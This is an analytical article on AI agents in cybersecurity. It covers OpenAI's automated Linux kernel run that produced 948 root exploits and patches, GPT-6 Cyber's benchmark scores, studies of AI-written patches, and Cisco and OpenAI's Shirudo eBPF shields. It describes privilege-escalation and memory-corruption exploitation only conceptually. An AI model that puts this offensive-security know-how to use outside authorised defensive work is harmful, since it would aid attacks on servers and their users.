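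OpenAI also used the method on its own systems. It says that in a recent "sprint", more than 250 people worked with its latest security models to find, confirm and fix flaws across the company, as urgently as if they were responding to a break-in. OpenAI published a chart of the urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as done over five weeks, with a note that this doesn't prove that anyone installed the fixes or independently verified them. Hintz hopes that agents will give a school district the protection of a large technology company, but OpenAI needed several times the staff of a typical school district's IT department as well as the agents.

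### The Linux kernel run

The largest demonstration so far involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and, in modified form, every Android phone. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated pipeline over the kernel's code. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the pipeline confirmed 948 flaws of one dangerous type and generated patches for them, at an API cost (the price of using the model) of $1.2 million.

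All 948 are local privilege escalation flaws. On a Linux machine, an ordinary account can change only its own files, while the "root" account can change anything. A privilege escalation flaw lets someone with an ordinary account become root. "Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, so these flaws don't let a stranger in from the internet. But an attacker who has stolen one employee's password for a shared server can use such a flaw to take control of the whole server.

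The pipeline had four stages, which Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes in outline:

- Discovery. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth examining. Analyst agents then read those parts closely and flagged suspicious logic.
- Validation. Triage agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could crash without harm. They reproduced 1,724 flaws.
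- Exploitability assessment. Other agents tested whether an attacker could really use the flaw to become root with the kernel's built-in defences switched on. The answer was yes for 948.
- Patch generation. The system drafted candidate patches for people to review.

The work follows nearly the same order as Cisco's Foundry specification, but adds patch-writing and a much harder test of severity. The severity test is the most convincing part of the project. A written report may be invented or exaggerated, but an agent that starts with an ordinary account and gains root access leaves little doubt that the flaw is real and serious. The test also helps maintainers set priorities, since someone who receives 1,724 reports at once would want to start with the 948 that lead to root access.

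*OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* (Fikar) reports that the run also found 219 flaws that leak information, each with a working demonstration. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) gives the duration as 30 hours. If so, the pipeline found a proven way to gain root access about every two minutes on average.

The cost is about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives $1,279, presumably because the exact total was slightly above $1.2 million. Both figures are small compared with the salary of a kernel security specialist, who might spend weeks on one such flaw. But they cover only the use of the model, not the work of the engineers who built the pipeline or the maintainers who have to read the patches.

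Reports disagree about which model produced the results. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes an unreleased model, while Fikar names GPT-5.6 Cyber. It was almost certainly GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI launched that model the day after publishing the results and credits it with the same totals of 1,724 and 948.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 kernel flaws with the same research harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model exploited 5.7 times as many, even though, as Fikar notes, developers had kept patching the kernel in the meantime. This counts against Grieco's slogan that the harness is the engine and the model only the accelerant, because OpenAI changed the model and kept the harness. Proof that both runs had the same budget would strengthen the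 comparison, but a difference in budget alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Two details make the total less alarming. A typical machine uses only a fraction of the kernel's code, since much of the rest supports hardware and features it doesn't have, so no single machine is exposed to all 948 flaws. And *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If those discussions began before the run, the agents rediscovered about 300 known flaws, though they would still have proved how serious those flaws were.

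The patches are the weakest part of the evidence. A patch fixes a flaw on a machine only after a maintainer accepts it and the machine's owner installs it. Three descriptions of the experiment treat the flaws as already fixed. Fadilpašić's headline says OpenAI found and patched nearly 1,000 flaws, Leong writes that the experiment "found and fixed" them, and OpenAI's own title refers to a thousand "fewer" paths to root. Fikar writes more precisely that the AI generated a patch for each flaw, and that individual kernel maintainers now have to review the patches and decide whether to include them. OpenAI describes the maintainers as "moving quickly", but how many of the 948 patches they had accepted by early December is unconfirmed. Without that number, nobody can say how good the patches were.

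The pipeline does at least have a strong way to test its own patches. It has a working attack for each of the 948 flaws, so it can apply a patch, repeat the attack and see whether the attack still succeeds. This test can show that a patch blocks that particular attack, but not that it removes the cause. It also can't show that the patched kernel still works on the huge range of machines that use it, which is a large part of what kernel maintainers worry about when they review a change.

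### What GPT-6 Cyber's scores measure

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, at first for a small group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within the limits researchers set. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI raised its risk rating for the model's security abilities from High to Critical.

The natural comparison is with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Cisco had access to around the time of the Las Vegas conversation. OpenAI published the model's scores on 22 June, alongside those of the general-purpose model it was based on.

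| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |

None of these tests requires the agent to fix anything. OpenAI said in the same announcement that patching had become the bottleneck, yet every score in it measures finding, proving or exploiting a flaw. The largest gain by far was in exploiting, and part of it may have come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI had made the Cyber version more willing to carry out authorised security work. The company partly acknowledged the lack of evidence on fixes, writing that what matters in practice is whether a model can find real flaws, separate them from noise and "help defenders land fixes safely", and that it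 was still evaluating this.

In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber 登场，性能提高 51%*, gives this as a relative improvement of about 51%. These scores are probably not comparable with the 39.5% reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, because the test seems to have changed. 杨 describes the November version as concerned with remote vulnerabilities, those that an attacker can use over a network, while OpenAI's June description mentions no such restriction. If the test had stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Cyber would have scored more than seven points below the model it replaced, which is possible but less likely.

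The work on Firefox is more informative because Mozilla, the browser's maker, is an outside organisation with its own reasons to be strict. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and candidate patches for the 81 new flaws, and according to 杨, Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

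Mozilla judged the severity itself, so these ratings don't depend on the model's assessment of its findings. The fixes are harder to interpret, because Mozilla's engineers may have used OpenAI's candidate patches unchanged, corrected them, or read the evidence and written their own. If they rewrote every patch, the fixes would not show that the model can fix Firefox. The model would still have saved them a lot of time, because evidence and a reliable test are often the most useful things a maintainer can receive.

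### What happens when somebody rechecks the patches

The AI Cyber Challenge was an early public test of automated patching. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the competition over two years and announced the results of the final in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams had to find and fix flaws with no human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for those. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

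These results are dated, since the models behind them are well over a year old and much weaker than GPT-6 Cyber. But they showed that a machine could go from unfamiliar code to a patch without human help. They also set the usual standard for success, which even the bad line in the invoicing software would meet: a patch counts if the input that triggered the flaw no longer does so and the program still passes its tests.

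*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) measured how often this happens. When human developers fix a flaw, they often add a new test based on a full understanding of what went wrong. The researchers collected 209 real flaws with such tests from 20 projects and had three leading AI repair systems patch them. Of the patches that met the usual standard, more than 40% failed the developers' added tests.

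Some of these failures were less serious than they sound. A developer's test may require a particular error message or a fix in a particular place, and a patch that fixes the flaw another way will fail it. The researchers treat the extra tests as a record of the developers' intentions as well as the security requirement. But they also list poor root-cause analysis among the patches' main weaknesses. So 40% is a fair estimate of the share of patches a maintainer would want changed, but too high for the share that leave the flaw in place.

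Research on ordinary bugs gives a lower figure. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three AI tools that had passed the official check on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. That check ran only some of each project's tests, and about 7.8% of the patches failed when the researchers ran the full set. The researchers then generated new tests to reveal differences between the AI's patch and the human one. Nearly 30% of the patches behaved differently, and on inspection more than a quarter of those were definitely wrong. Together, the two problems had inflated the tools' success rates by about six percentage points.

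Six points is tolerable for ordinary bugs, where the remaining mistakes affect users at random and may go unnoticed. The same error rate does more harm in security, because an attacker can read the published patch, see which line changed and look for a way around it. Meanwhile, a team that believes it has fixed the flaw has stopped looking.

Maintainers apply stricter standards than automated tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches that had passed the automatic checks. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, for reasons ranging from untidy code to patches that broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the agents couldn't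 revise them in response to comments, as a human contributor could. The acceptance rate for current agents in normal use should therefore be higher.

OpenAI's record with open-source projects suggests a similar success rate. By August 2026 its researchers and partners had reported 858 issues in 41 projects, according to OpenAI. They had produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143 (54%). Some of the other 120 were surely still waiting for review, so the final share will be higher. But these patches had a great deal of human help. In the part called Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the models are good at finding and patching flaws but also produce "a high volume of false positives".

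The kernel patches probably won't match either figure exactly. GPT-6 Cyber is a stronger model than any in these studies, and its pipeline had a working attack to test each patch against. But the kernel's standards for patches are among the strictest. If maintainers asked for changes to 40% of the patches, the rate at which the older repair systems failed the extra tests, they would send back about 380 of the 948. If the newer model halved that rate, they would still send back about 190, and they would have to read all 948 closely to find them.

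## How quickly do fixes reach the systems that need them?

Even if the Linux maintainers accepted all 948 of OpenAI's kernel patches, no server would be safer until its owner installed a kernel that contained them. Until then, publishing the patches could put servers at greater risk, because they show attackers which mistakes to look for.

### From the vendor to the customer's machine

The vendor of the invoicing software has fixed the PDF download and tested the fix, but five hundred businesses still run the old version. Announcing a flaw before a fix is available mostly helps attackers, so whoever found it normally keeps quiet until the fix is ready. The vendor then publishes the fix with an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and the update to install. If the vendor releases updates on a schedule, it may hold a finished fix for another week or two before publishing it.

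Customers then have to install the update. The wholesaler's IT staff first install it on a test system and check that orders, accounts and the connection to the bank still work. If the accounting program needs an older version of a component that the update replaces, they have to wait for that program's maker as well. They also need an hour when the server can be off, which a warehouse that ships day and night may allow once a month. Bisi (2026), writing in *Shirudo* as the leader of a technical team, says that patching everything immediately is still the right goal but "rarely an operational plan". Bisi lists much the same obstacles, along with formal approval of changes, old systems and equipment from other suppliers.

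Customers have good reason to test, since anyone who installs a faulty patch untested may swap a security flaw for a broken warehouse.

Cisco's *Resilient Infrastructure* warns customers that the company issues no new security fixes for a product after its End of Vulnerability Support date. A network switch can keep working for years after that date, and if it shares code with newer models, each advisory for those models may also help attackers find flaws in it. A school can't patch unsupported switches, even with the agents that Hintz hopes schools will have. It has to buy new ones, and Cisco has a commercial interest in selling them.

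### How long patching takes and how soon attacks begin

Estimates of the usual delay vary with what people count. Zorz (2026), in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*, says that testing and deploying a patch takes days or weeks. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, reports that Thomas Graf, Cisco's chief technology officer for security, says it can take weeks or even months to produce a fix for widely used software and get it onto every major system. Graf's estimate also includes the time needed to write the fix and for the slowest organisations to install it.

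Measurements from before the current generation of models suggest that attackers exploited flaws faster than organisations fixed them. In its 2025 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of a group of attacked flaws in firewalls, remote-access devices and similar equipment over the year. The median time to fix them was 32 days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, but on those numbers an organisation that patched at the median speed would have stayed exposed for almost four weeks after attacks began.

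Graf goes further and says that the mean time to exploitation has become negative, but he gives no figure. Time to exploitation is the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first known attack, so an attack ten days before disclosure counts as −10. If attackers first exploited five flaws at +20, +3, +1, −10 and −24 days, the mean would be −2 days, even though they exploited three of the five only after disclosure. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that most attacks come before disclosure. It also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

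Graf uses the statistic to argue that taking weeks to patch is no longer acceptable. He may well be right, but the negative part of the average is poor support for his argument. When attackers use a flaw before anyone else knows about it, neither faster patching nor a temporary protection designed around that flaw helps against those first attacks. Faster patching can prevent the wave of attacks that follows disclosure, when many more people know how the flaw works. A figure for the delay between disclosure and widespread attack would support his argument better.

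### Maintainers with too many reports

Faster discovery has also added work at the start of this process. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects run by very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Those developers now receive large numbers of AI-generated reports. Many are false, so somebody has to read each one to check it.

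Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits in June 2026, is meant to give maintainers help along with the reports. OpenAI pays for the security researchers and supplies the models. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, and the security firm Calif also take part. For each project, the maintainers first discuss their priorities and how they want to receive reports. The researchers remove duplicates and check both the flaws and the patches before passing anything on. Participating projects also get ChatGPT subscriptions, credit for using OpenAI's models and conditional access to Codex Security.

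More than 30 projects had signed up at the launch, including cURL, a data transfer tool that a vast number of other programs rely on, and the programming languages Python and Go. In the first five-day sprint, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review and maintainers merged dozens of patches. OpenAI counted 143 patches accepted by August, so the pace seems to have dropped after the sprint, though later patches may have been harder.

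The scheme puts experts between the model and the maintainer, where the shortage is, but experts are scarce too. By August the scheme had reached 41 projects, while Athena, a similar effort by the software security company Chainguard, had taken in findings on more than 500. Chainguard reports in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that Athena had collected more than 40,000 findings since June, rated 42% of them critical or high, and produced more than 2,000 patches.

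Chainguard says that writing fixes was never the bottleneck, and that the hard part is disclosing them responsibly at this scale. Its numbers only partly support this, since it had one patch for every twenty findings. But many of the unpatched findings may not need a new patch. Chainguard found that a large share of the flaws affect only old versions of a program, because its models scan the old software that organisations have installed.

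For each of the first fifty flaws that Chainguard chose to disclose, starting on 28 September, the project's developers had already corrected the mistake in the current version, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had entered it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A customer's scanner compares installed software with that catalogue, so it doesn't report these flaws. The developers usually won't repair the old version, and their advice to upgrade is reasonable. For people who can't upgrade yet, Chainguard publishes a patch and a list of the affected versions that scanners can read. The delay for these flaws is entirely in getting the existing fix installed.

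The US government has an AI vulnerability clearinghouse and a scheme called Project Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, so that a maintainer doesn't receive five reports when five companies discover the same flaw. Chainguard, which favours Gold Eagle, says it deals with what happens after models find flaws: who learns of a flaw first, how fast the fix reaches the people who run the software, and whether operators who can't move as fast as attackers get a head start.

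A hospital that needs three weeks to arrange downtime would be much safer if it heard about a flaw three weeks before the public did. But each extra recipient could leak the details, and there are thousands of hospitals. Telling fewer organisations would make a leak less likely but would leave out most of the slow ones that need the warning. Chainguard's description explains the aim but gives no evidence of results.

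### Cisco's new timetable

Axios reported that since July Cisco has published newly fixed flaws in its own products twice a month instead of once, and that a week before each release it announces which technologies and platforms the fixes will affect. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for the next release drops from about fifteen days to about seven and a half.

A week is a modest gain for a customer that takes a month to install anything, and that customer now has 24 rounds of testing a year instead of 12. The advance notice probably helps more. A hospital that knows its firewalls are on next week's list can schedule downtime and staff before the fix arrives. Attackers can also see the list, but they learn very little from the name of a product line.

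In *Strengthening the Foundation*, the blog post that announced the change, Cisco says it will still release fixes outside the schedule for emergencies, such as a flaw that attackers are already using or one that an outsider found before Cisco did. It also says that work on important flaws found by AI will take priority over new features in the affected products, which it calls "a direct trade-off" and "the right one." Cisco has not published a total for its scan, so this willingness to delay features is perhaps the best public sign that its agents found many flaws.

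Cisco has also stopped publishing individual advisories for most low-risk flaws. It now reserves detailed technical information for flaws that are severe, under attack or likely to be attacked, and discloses the rest in less detail. Its rules for open-source and other outside components stay the same. The change should have little effect on customers that install every release, but those that use advisories to decide which updates to skip will have less information to help them notice when an attacker could combine two minor flaws into a serious attack, as is sometimes possible.

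### How Shirudo works

The last delay is between the release of a fix and the restart that puts it into use, and neither a better timetable nor more help for maintainers removes it. Shirudo is meant to protect systems during this period with temporary defences called runtime shields. Wheatley describes Shirudo as the first part of a Secure Infrastructure Project, in which the two companies want to make computing systems secure by default.

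Shirudo relies mainly on eBPF, a Linux feature more than a decade old that runs small programs at set points inside the kernel. The kernel handles all of a program's requests to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. An eBPF program attached to one of these points can record each request, and at some points it can refuse one. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it is safe to run, for example that it will finish and can't read memory it has no right to. Thomas Graf and Liz Rice explain in Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* that changes to the kernel itself had to be coded, released and packaged before users got them, and that eBPF offered a way to avoid that wait.

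Isovalent, the Cisco subsidiary that develops Shirudo, already had an eBPF security tool called Tetragon, which underlies the Live Protect feature in Cisco's equipment. People control Tetragon by writing rules in a policy language. For Shirudo, Isovalent rewrote the tool without the policy language so that an AI agent can write the protective program directly. Graf and Rice argue that such languages hide detail to help people, and that agents don't need this help because they are good at code and can take in huge amounts of context.

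Isovalent is probably right that removing the policy language lets agents write more precise shields, but that language also limited what a mistaken rule could do and was easy for a person to read. An engineer still has to approve a Shirudo shield, but must now understand a model-written program that runs inside the kernel, and do so while a known flaw is open to attack.

An agent first uses eBPF programs to observe what the machine is doing, including which programs use the faulty part of the kernel and how. The agent then writes a shield and runs it in monitoring mode, which records what the shield would have blocked without blocking anything. The team can also test the shield against a working attack. If it stops the attack and doesn't disrupt ordinary work, an operator approves it and signs it with a cryptographic key.

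Each protected machine fetches the signed shield from a central store, checks the signature and loads the shield without restarting. Shirudo runs no service that listens for outside commands, so attackers have one less thing to connect to. According to Bisi, the last step is for a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to record every shield the machine loads or removes. The operator can later compare this record with the list of shields the team released.

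People therefore decide whether to use a shield, when it starts to block and who holds the key, which Cisco sums up as "people keep the keys". Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) counts the separation between writing a shield and approving it among the design's strengths, because a company can let a model draft protections without letting it change a live kernel by itself. The separation also limits how quickly a shield can be deployed. Wheatley reports that Shirudo deploys signed shields in milliseconds, but that can only be the time to load one, because testing and approval come first and take as long as people need.

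### A flaw shielded on day 1 and patched on day 30

The wholesaler runs its warehouse on sixty Linux servers, which it can restart only on the last Sunday of the month. Thirty days before the next restart, Linux developers publish an advisory and a fix for a flaw in the kernel. One kernel function copies a list of settings from any program that calls it into a space with room for 64 entries, without checking the list's length. A longer list overwrites the memory next to that space, and the right entries give the program's user root access, so anyone with a warehouse clerk's password could take over a server.

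On the morning of day 1, an agent reads the advisory and the fix. It attaches a small eBPF program to the function to record which programs call it. After two hours it has counted 340 calls, all from the backup program and none with more than 20 entries.

The agent's first shield blocks every call from an ordinary account, and it stops the attack on a test server. In monitoring mode on the live servers, however, its log shows that it would also have blocked the backup program's calls, and the company would have lost its backups. The agent narrows the rule to block only lists longer than 64 entries. The new version still stops the attack, and its log stays empty for the rest of the day. At four o'clock the security engineer reads the code and the log, repeats the attack on the test server and signs the shield. All sixty servers load it within minutes.

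The wholesaler's Linux supplier releases the corrected kernel on day 5. In testing, it stops the label printers from working, and a version that fixes this arrives on day 19. On day 30 the servers restart with the patched kernel, and the engineer removes the shield.

The shield cut the time the servers were open to a publicly known flaw from thirty days to one. If attackers had been using the flaw for ten days before the advisory, the total fell from forty days to eleven, a smaller proportional reduction. Loading the shield also doesn't remove an attacker who gained root access during those eleven days.

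### What a shield can't do

The attack in this example is relatively easy to block because a single number distinguishes it from normal use. Many kernel flaws are harder to separate from normal activity. In one common type, one part of the kernel releases a piece of memory while another is still using it. Each request involved can look normal because only the timing is wrong. A shield that inspects requests one by one may therefore have to block the whole feature, which causes problems only if something, such as the backup program, uses it.

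The missing check in the invoicing software would be harder still, because the kernel has no record of who owns invoice 1042 and so can't distinguish a customer downloading her own invoice from one downloading someone else's. For flaws that eBPF handles badly, Shirudo can instead change the application's code, according to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026). The current version does this for programs written in Java. If the invoicing software were in Java, an agent could in principle add the ownership check that way, but this would be very close to writing the patch.

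The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the most detailed account of the project's documentation in *OpenAIとシスコ、Linuxを止めずに守る「Shirudo」公開 正式版前で実運用は「まだ」* (2026). The article also compares Shirudo with live patching, an older method that replaces a faulty kernel function with a corrected one while the machine runs.

| Method | What changes | Restart needed? | Is the flaw still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirudo shield in the kernel | Refuses a dangerous request before the faulty code runs | No | Yes |
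| Shirudo shield in a Java program | Adds a check inside the program | Yes, of the program, under the published instructions | Yes |
| Live patch | Replaces the faulty kernel function | No | No |
| Full kernel update | Replaces the kernel | Yes, of the machine | No |

Where a live patch exists, it protects better than a shield because it removes the bug itself. Shirudo's advantage is that one shield can work on several kernel versions. The project's documentation suggests using a shield until the live patch arrives and then removing the shield.

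A shield can still block legitimate work even if the log is clean. The engineer in the example watched for less than a day, so she would not have seen a stocktaking program that runs on the last night of the month. A narrow rule like hers would not affect that program, but a broad one could stop it on the night it is needed. The risk grows with the number of shields. If discovery continues at its present rate, a company might have dozens active at once, each needing approval, monitoring and eventual removal. The company may also be tempted to let the patch slip from day 30 to day 90 because the shield seems to be working.

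Shirudo needs a great deal of power over the machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, a signature lets the kernel verify who produced an eBPF program and that nobody has altered it since. Signed programs still need the usual privileges and safety checks, and the kernel on its own still accepts unsigned programs. Shirudo, however, refuses any eBPF program that doesn't come through a signed loader once the machine has started. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), in *shirudo*, a talk for Linux developers in Prague, present this as a defence against an intruder who has become root and tries to tamper with the protections. By design, even root can't remove a kernel shield without the signing key.

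The key then becomes one of the most valuable things the company owns, because whoever steals it can sign programs for the kernel of every protected machine. If a faulty shield starts blocking orders at three in the morning, an administrator without the key can do no more about it than an intruder could. A valid signature identifies who made the shield but doesn't guarantee that the shield is correct.

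According to 日本時事新聞, the strict rule also stops three well-known eBPF programs from running alongside Shirudo unless someone rebuilds them in signed form. One is Falco, which many companies use to detect attacks, so installing Shirudo could disable a defence they already have. Another is Cilium, which Isovalent itself makes.

### What Cisco and OpenAI have tested

Shirudo is not ready for production, according to its own documentation. It needs a TPM 2.0 chip and a development version of the Linux kernel with Shirudo's own modifications, which standard Linux doesn't include. 日本時事新聞 notes that neither company mentioned the special kernel or the pre-release status in its announcement. Shirudo spares companies a restart when a flaw appears, but only if they have already tested the new kernel and restarted into it.

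Linuxiac lists hard-to-update embedded devices among Shirudo's intended uses. These devices need shields most, but they are also the least likely to have the right chip or to accept an experimental kernel. Linuxiac also says Shirudo supports three processor families, but the documentation reports only partial testing on the second and no successful start on the third.

The main demonstration involved Java4Shell, a flaw in the widely used OpenJDK version of Java that became public on 17 November 2026. Java programs often decode data from a text format called Base64, and a mistake in the decoder let a specially made input corrupt the program's memory. OpenAI says that a shield written by Codex blocked an attempted attack on a running copy of the search program Elasticsearch without a restart. According to Isovalent's log, the test took place the day after disclosure, so this is a real example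 of a shield on day 1. Calif had found the flaw in October, also with the help of Codex.

The shield added a check to the Java code and didn't use eBPF. According to the log, it refused a 65-character input about 0.02 seconds after it started, and Calif's published example of the attack is the same length. A check that stops a known example might miss a variation on it. Isovalent is careful to say only that the shield appears to be effective.

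The test also went further than the project's published instructions. Isovalent attached the shield to a running program, but under those instructions Java shields are loaded when the program starts. Anyone who follows them has to restart Elasticsearch, which the demonstration was supposed to avoid. Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, recommends installing the fixed version of Java, or changing a startup setting if that isn't possible straight away. Changing the setting also requires a restart, but not a new kernel or pre-release software.

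Cisco says that Shirudo also blocked an attack on a flaw in PHP, a language used for websites. Frontier points out that both results come from the companies themselves and do not establish reliability across a typical company's servers. Zorz makes the same point about Java4Shell, since the people who built the tool also ran the test and set its conditions. Bisi has tried only Isovalent's training exercise, and the French trade site LeMagIT writes in *Shirudo* (2026) that the project has not yet been tested in the real world. No independent test of a shield was public by early December.

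Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could take fifty known flaws, have an agent write a shield for each, and then attack with variations the agent had never seen while normal work continued on the same machines. The share of attacks stopped and the share of ordinary requests refused would be far better evidence about Shirudo than one blocked input. Until somebody publishes those figures, a company with a flaw to fix today is better off with live patches, its vendor's workarounds and an earlier restart.

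## What can AI agents do during an attack?

Patches and runtime shields don't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the login is technically valid. The security operations centre has to notice the intruder, work out what they have done and shut them out. AI agents now do much of the investigation, but they rarely shut anyone out without a person's approval.

### One suspicious login

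At 2.47 on a Tuesday morning, a warehouse clerk's account logs in to the wholesaler's network with the correct password, from a country where the company has no staff. Two minutes later, the account opens a folder of customer contracts that the clerk has never used.

Ordinary software raises the alert. A detection rule compares each login with the account's history, and this login came from an unusual place at an unusual time. Agents can help write such rules but are not needed to run them.

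An agent can do the triage alone. It looks up the clerk's shifts and holidays, checks whether the foreign address is on lists of known attackers, and searches for other accounts that have logged in from there. None of this is hard for a person, but the answers are in different systems and an analyst may have to repeat the search a hundred times a day. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a security operations centre, found that existing tools helped analysts with single lookups but did little to help them combine evidence. Two researchers who triaged alerts there built an agent to gather the evidence and draft the report. They used it on their own alerts first, then offered it for the last four months of the study to experienced analysts, who still made the final decision.

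If the clerk isn't travelling and the alert looks real, the investigation begins. Cisco engineers built an agent for this step at the Las Vegas conference, where the company ran a security operations centre for the event's network. Cisco says an analyst enters an incident number, and the agent searches the logs and recorded network traffic, choosing each search based on the last result. It then writes a report for a person to verify. The engineers had hoped to run models on their own hardware but couldn't make them stable in time, so they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In the clerk's case, such an agent might find that the account copied 300 contracts and then tried the same password on the accounts server.

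Most agents ask an analyst for approval before containment, the step that cuts the intruder off. The agent may recommend ending the session, locking the account and blocking the foreign address. Cisco said that at the conference, "agents summarized and recommended; analysts validated and decided".

People also do most of the recovery. They ring the clerk, issue a new password and check whether the intruder has left another way in. An agent can save them time by listing every file the account opened. The wholesaler's managers decide whether to tell the customers whose contracts the intruder copied.

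The conference network carried 43,322 usernames and passwords in readable form, from 686 devices or accounts. In some of these cases, the team let software warn the attendee and close the incident without a person. This is a sensible place to start, since the evidence is clear and a mistaken warning takes up a minute of somebody's time. Oppenheimer writes in *Machine Speed, Human Judgment* that the result of the operation as a whole "was not autonomous security operations."

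### What Cisco had on sale in June

Cisco's announcements of 2 June went further than this, but much of what they described was not yet available. The Cloud Control platform went on limited release in the United States that day, but Cisco described the agents in the future tense, saying that operators "will be able to" work with agents that spot trouble, find the cause, test a fix and apply it.

The keynote demonstration concerned a network fault, not an attack. A cable plugged into the wrong port had created a loop in the network. An AI assistant traced the cause and proposed a fix, and the operator could then choose to have it applied automatically next time. SiliconANGLE's *Five takeaways from the Cisco Live keynotes* (2026) reports that Patel called this choice "the autonomy dial". UC Today's *Cisco overhauls its infrastructure stack as the agentic AI race heats up* reports that, by default,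 recommendations wait in a queue with confidence scores until a person has reviewed them.

The tools for security operations centres come from Splunk, a Cisco company whose software collects and searches logs. Regalado describes six agents in *Defending at Machine Speed*. They write detection rules, turn a company's written procedures into response plans, triage alerts, explain malicious scripts, guide the response and build automated workflows.

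| Product | Purpose | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Control | Staff and agents run networks together | Limited US release |
| Agentic Actions | Finds and fixes network faults | Beta test |
| Cloud Control Studio | Customers build their own agents and applications | Planned for late 2026 |
| Automated Threat Analysis | Follows suspicious links and files to see what they do | On sale |
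| Splunk's six security agents | Detection, triage and response | Launch announced without a sale date |
| Entity Analytics | Shows which users and machines are at risk | Planned |
| Splunk Agent Builder | Customers build agents inside Splunk | Trial; on sale from autumn |

Slides from Cisco (2026), dated 23 June, give the status of Agentic Actions, and *Accelerating the Agentic Enterprise* (Lialias, 2026) gives that of Agent Builder. Cisco had already promised the triage agent in September 2025, for release in 2026. All six agents are now part of Splunk Enterprise Security 8.6, but triage and guided response require the Premier edition, and customers who run Splunk on their own machines have to wait. Mitra writes in *From AI Assistance to Agentic Action* that humans "still approve high-impact actions".

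OpenAI's part in Cloud Control was smaller than its joint appearance with Cisco in Las Vegas might suggest. In App Builder, part of Cloud Control Studio, a customer describes an application in plain language and Codex writes it. Nellis (2026), in *Cisco rolls out software tools to protect IT systems from AI agents*, reported for Reuters that customers would also use Codex to build agents that "block and remove hackers", and that Cisco would take a share of the sales. In both descriptions, Codex writes the tools before an attack, and neither mentions an OpenAI model watching a network or locking an account. Cisco says Cloud Control uses a mix of Cisco's own models and frontier models for reasoning, but it does not name the frontier models, so OpenAI's may be among them.

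Other companies use OpenAI's models closer to live attacks. OpenAI lists Proofpoint, whose agent investigates incidents and recommends next steps for people to approve, and Elastic, which uses the models to help triage alerts. For Cisco, OpenAI lists only the scanning work in AI Defense.

### The arithmetic of alerts

So many of these products do triage because false alarms far outnumber real attacks. For example, a company's systems might record a million events a day, 10 of them malicious. If its detection rules catch 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, analysts receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real alerts.

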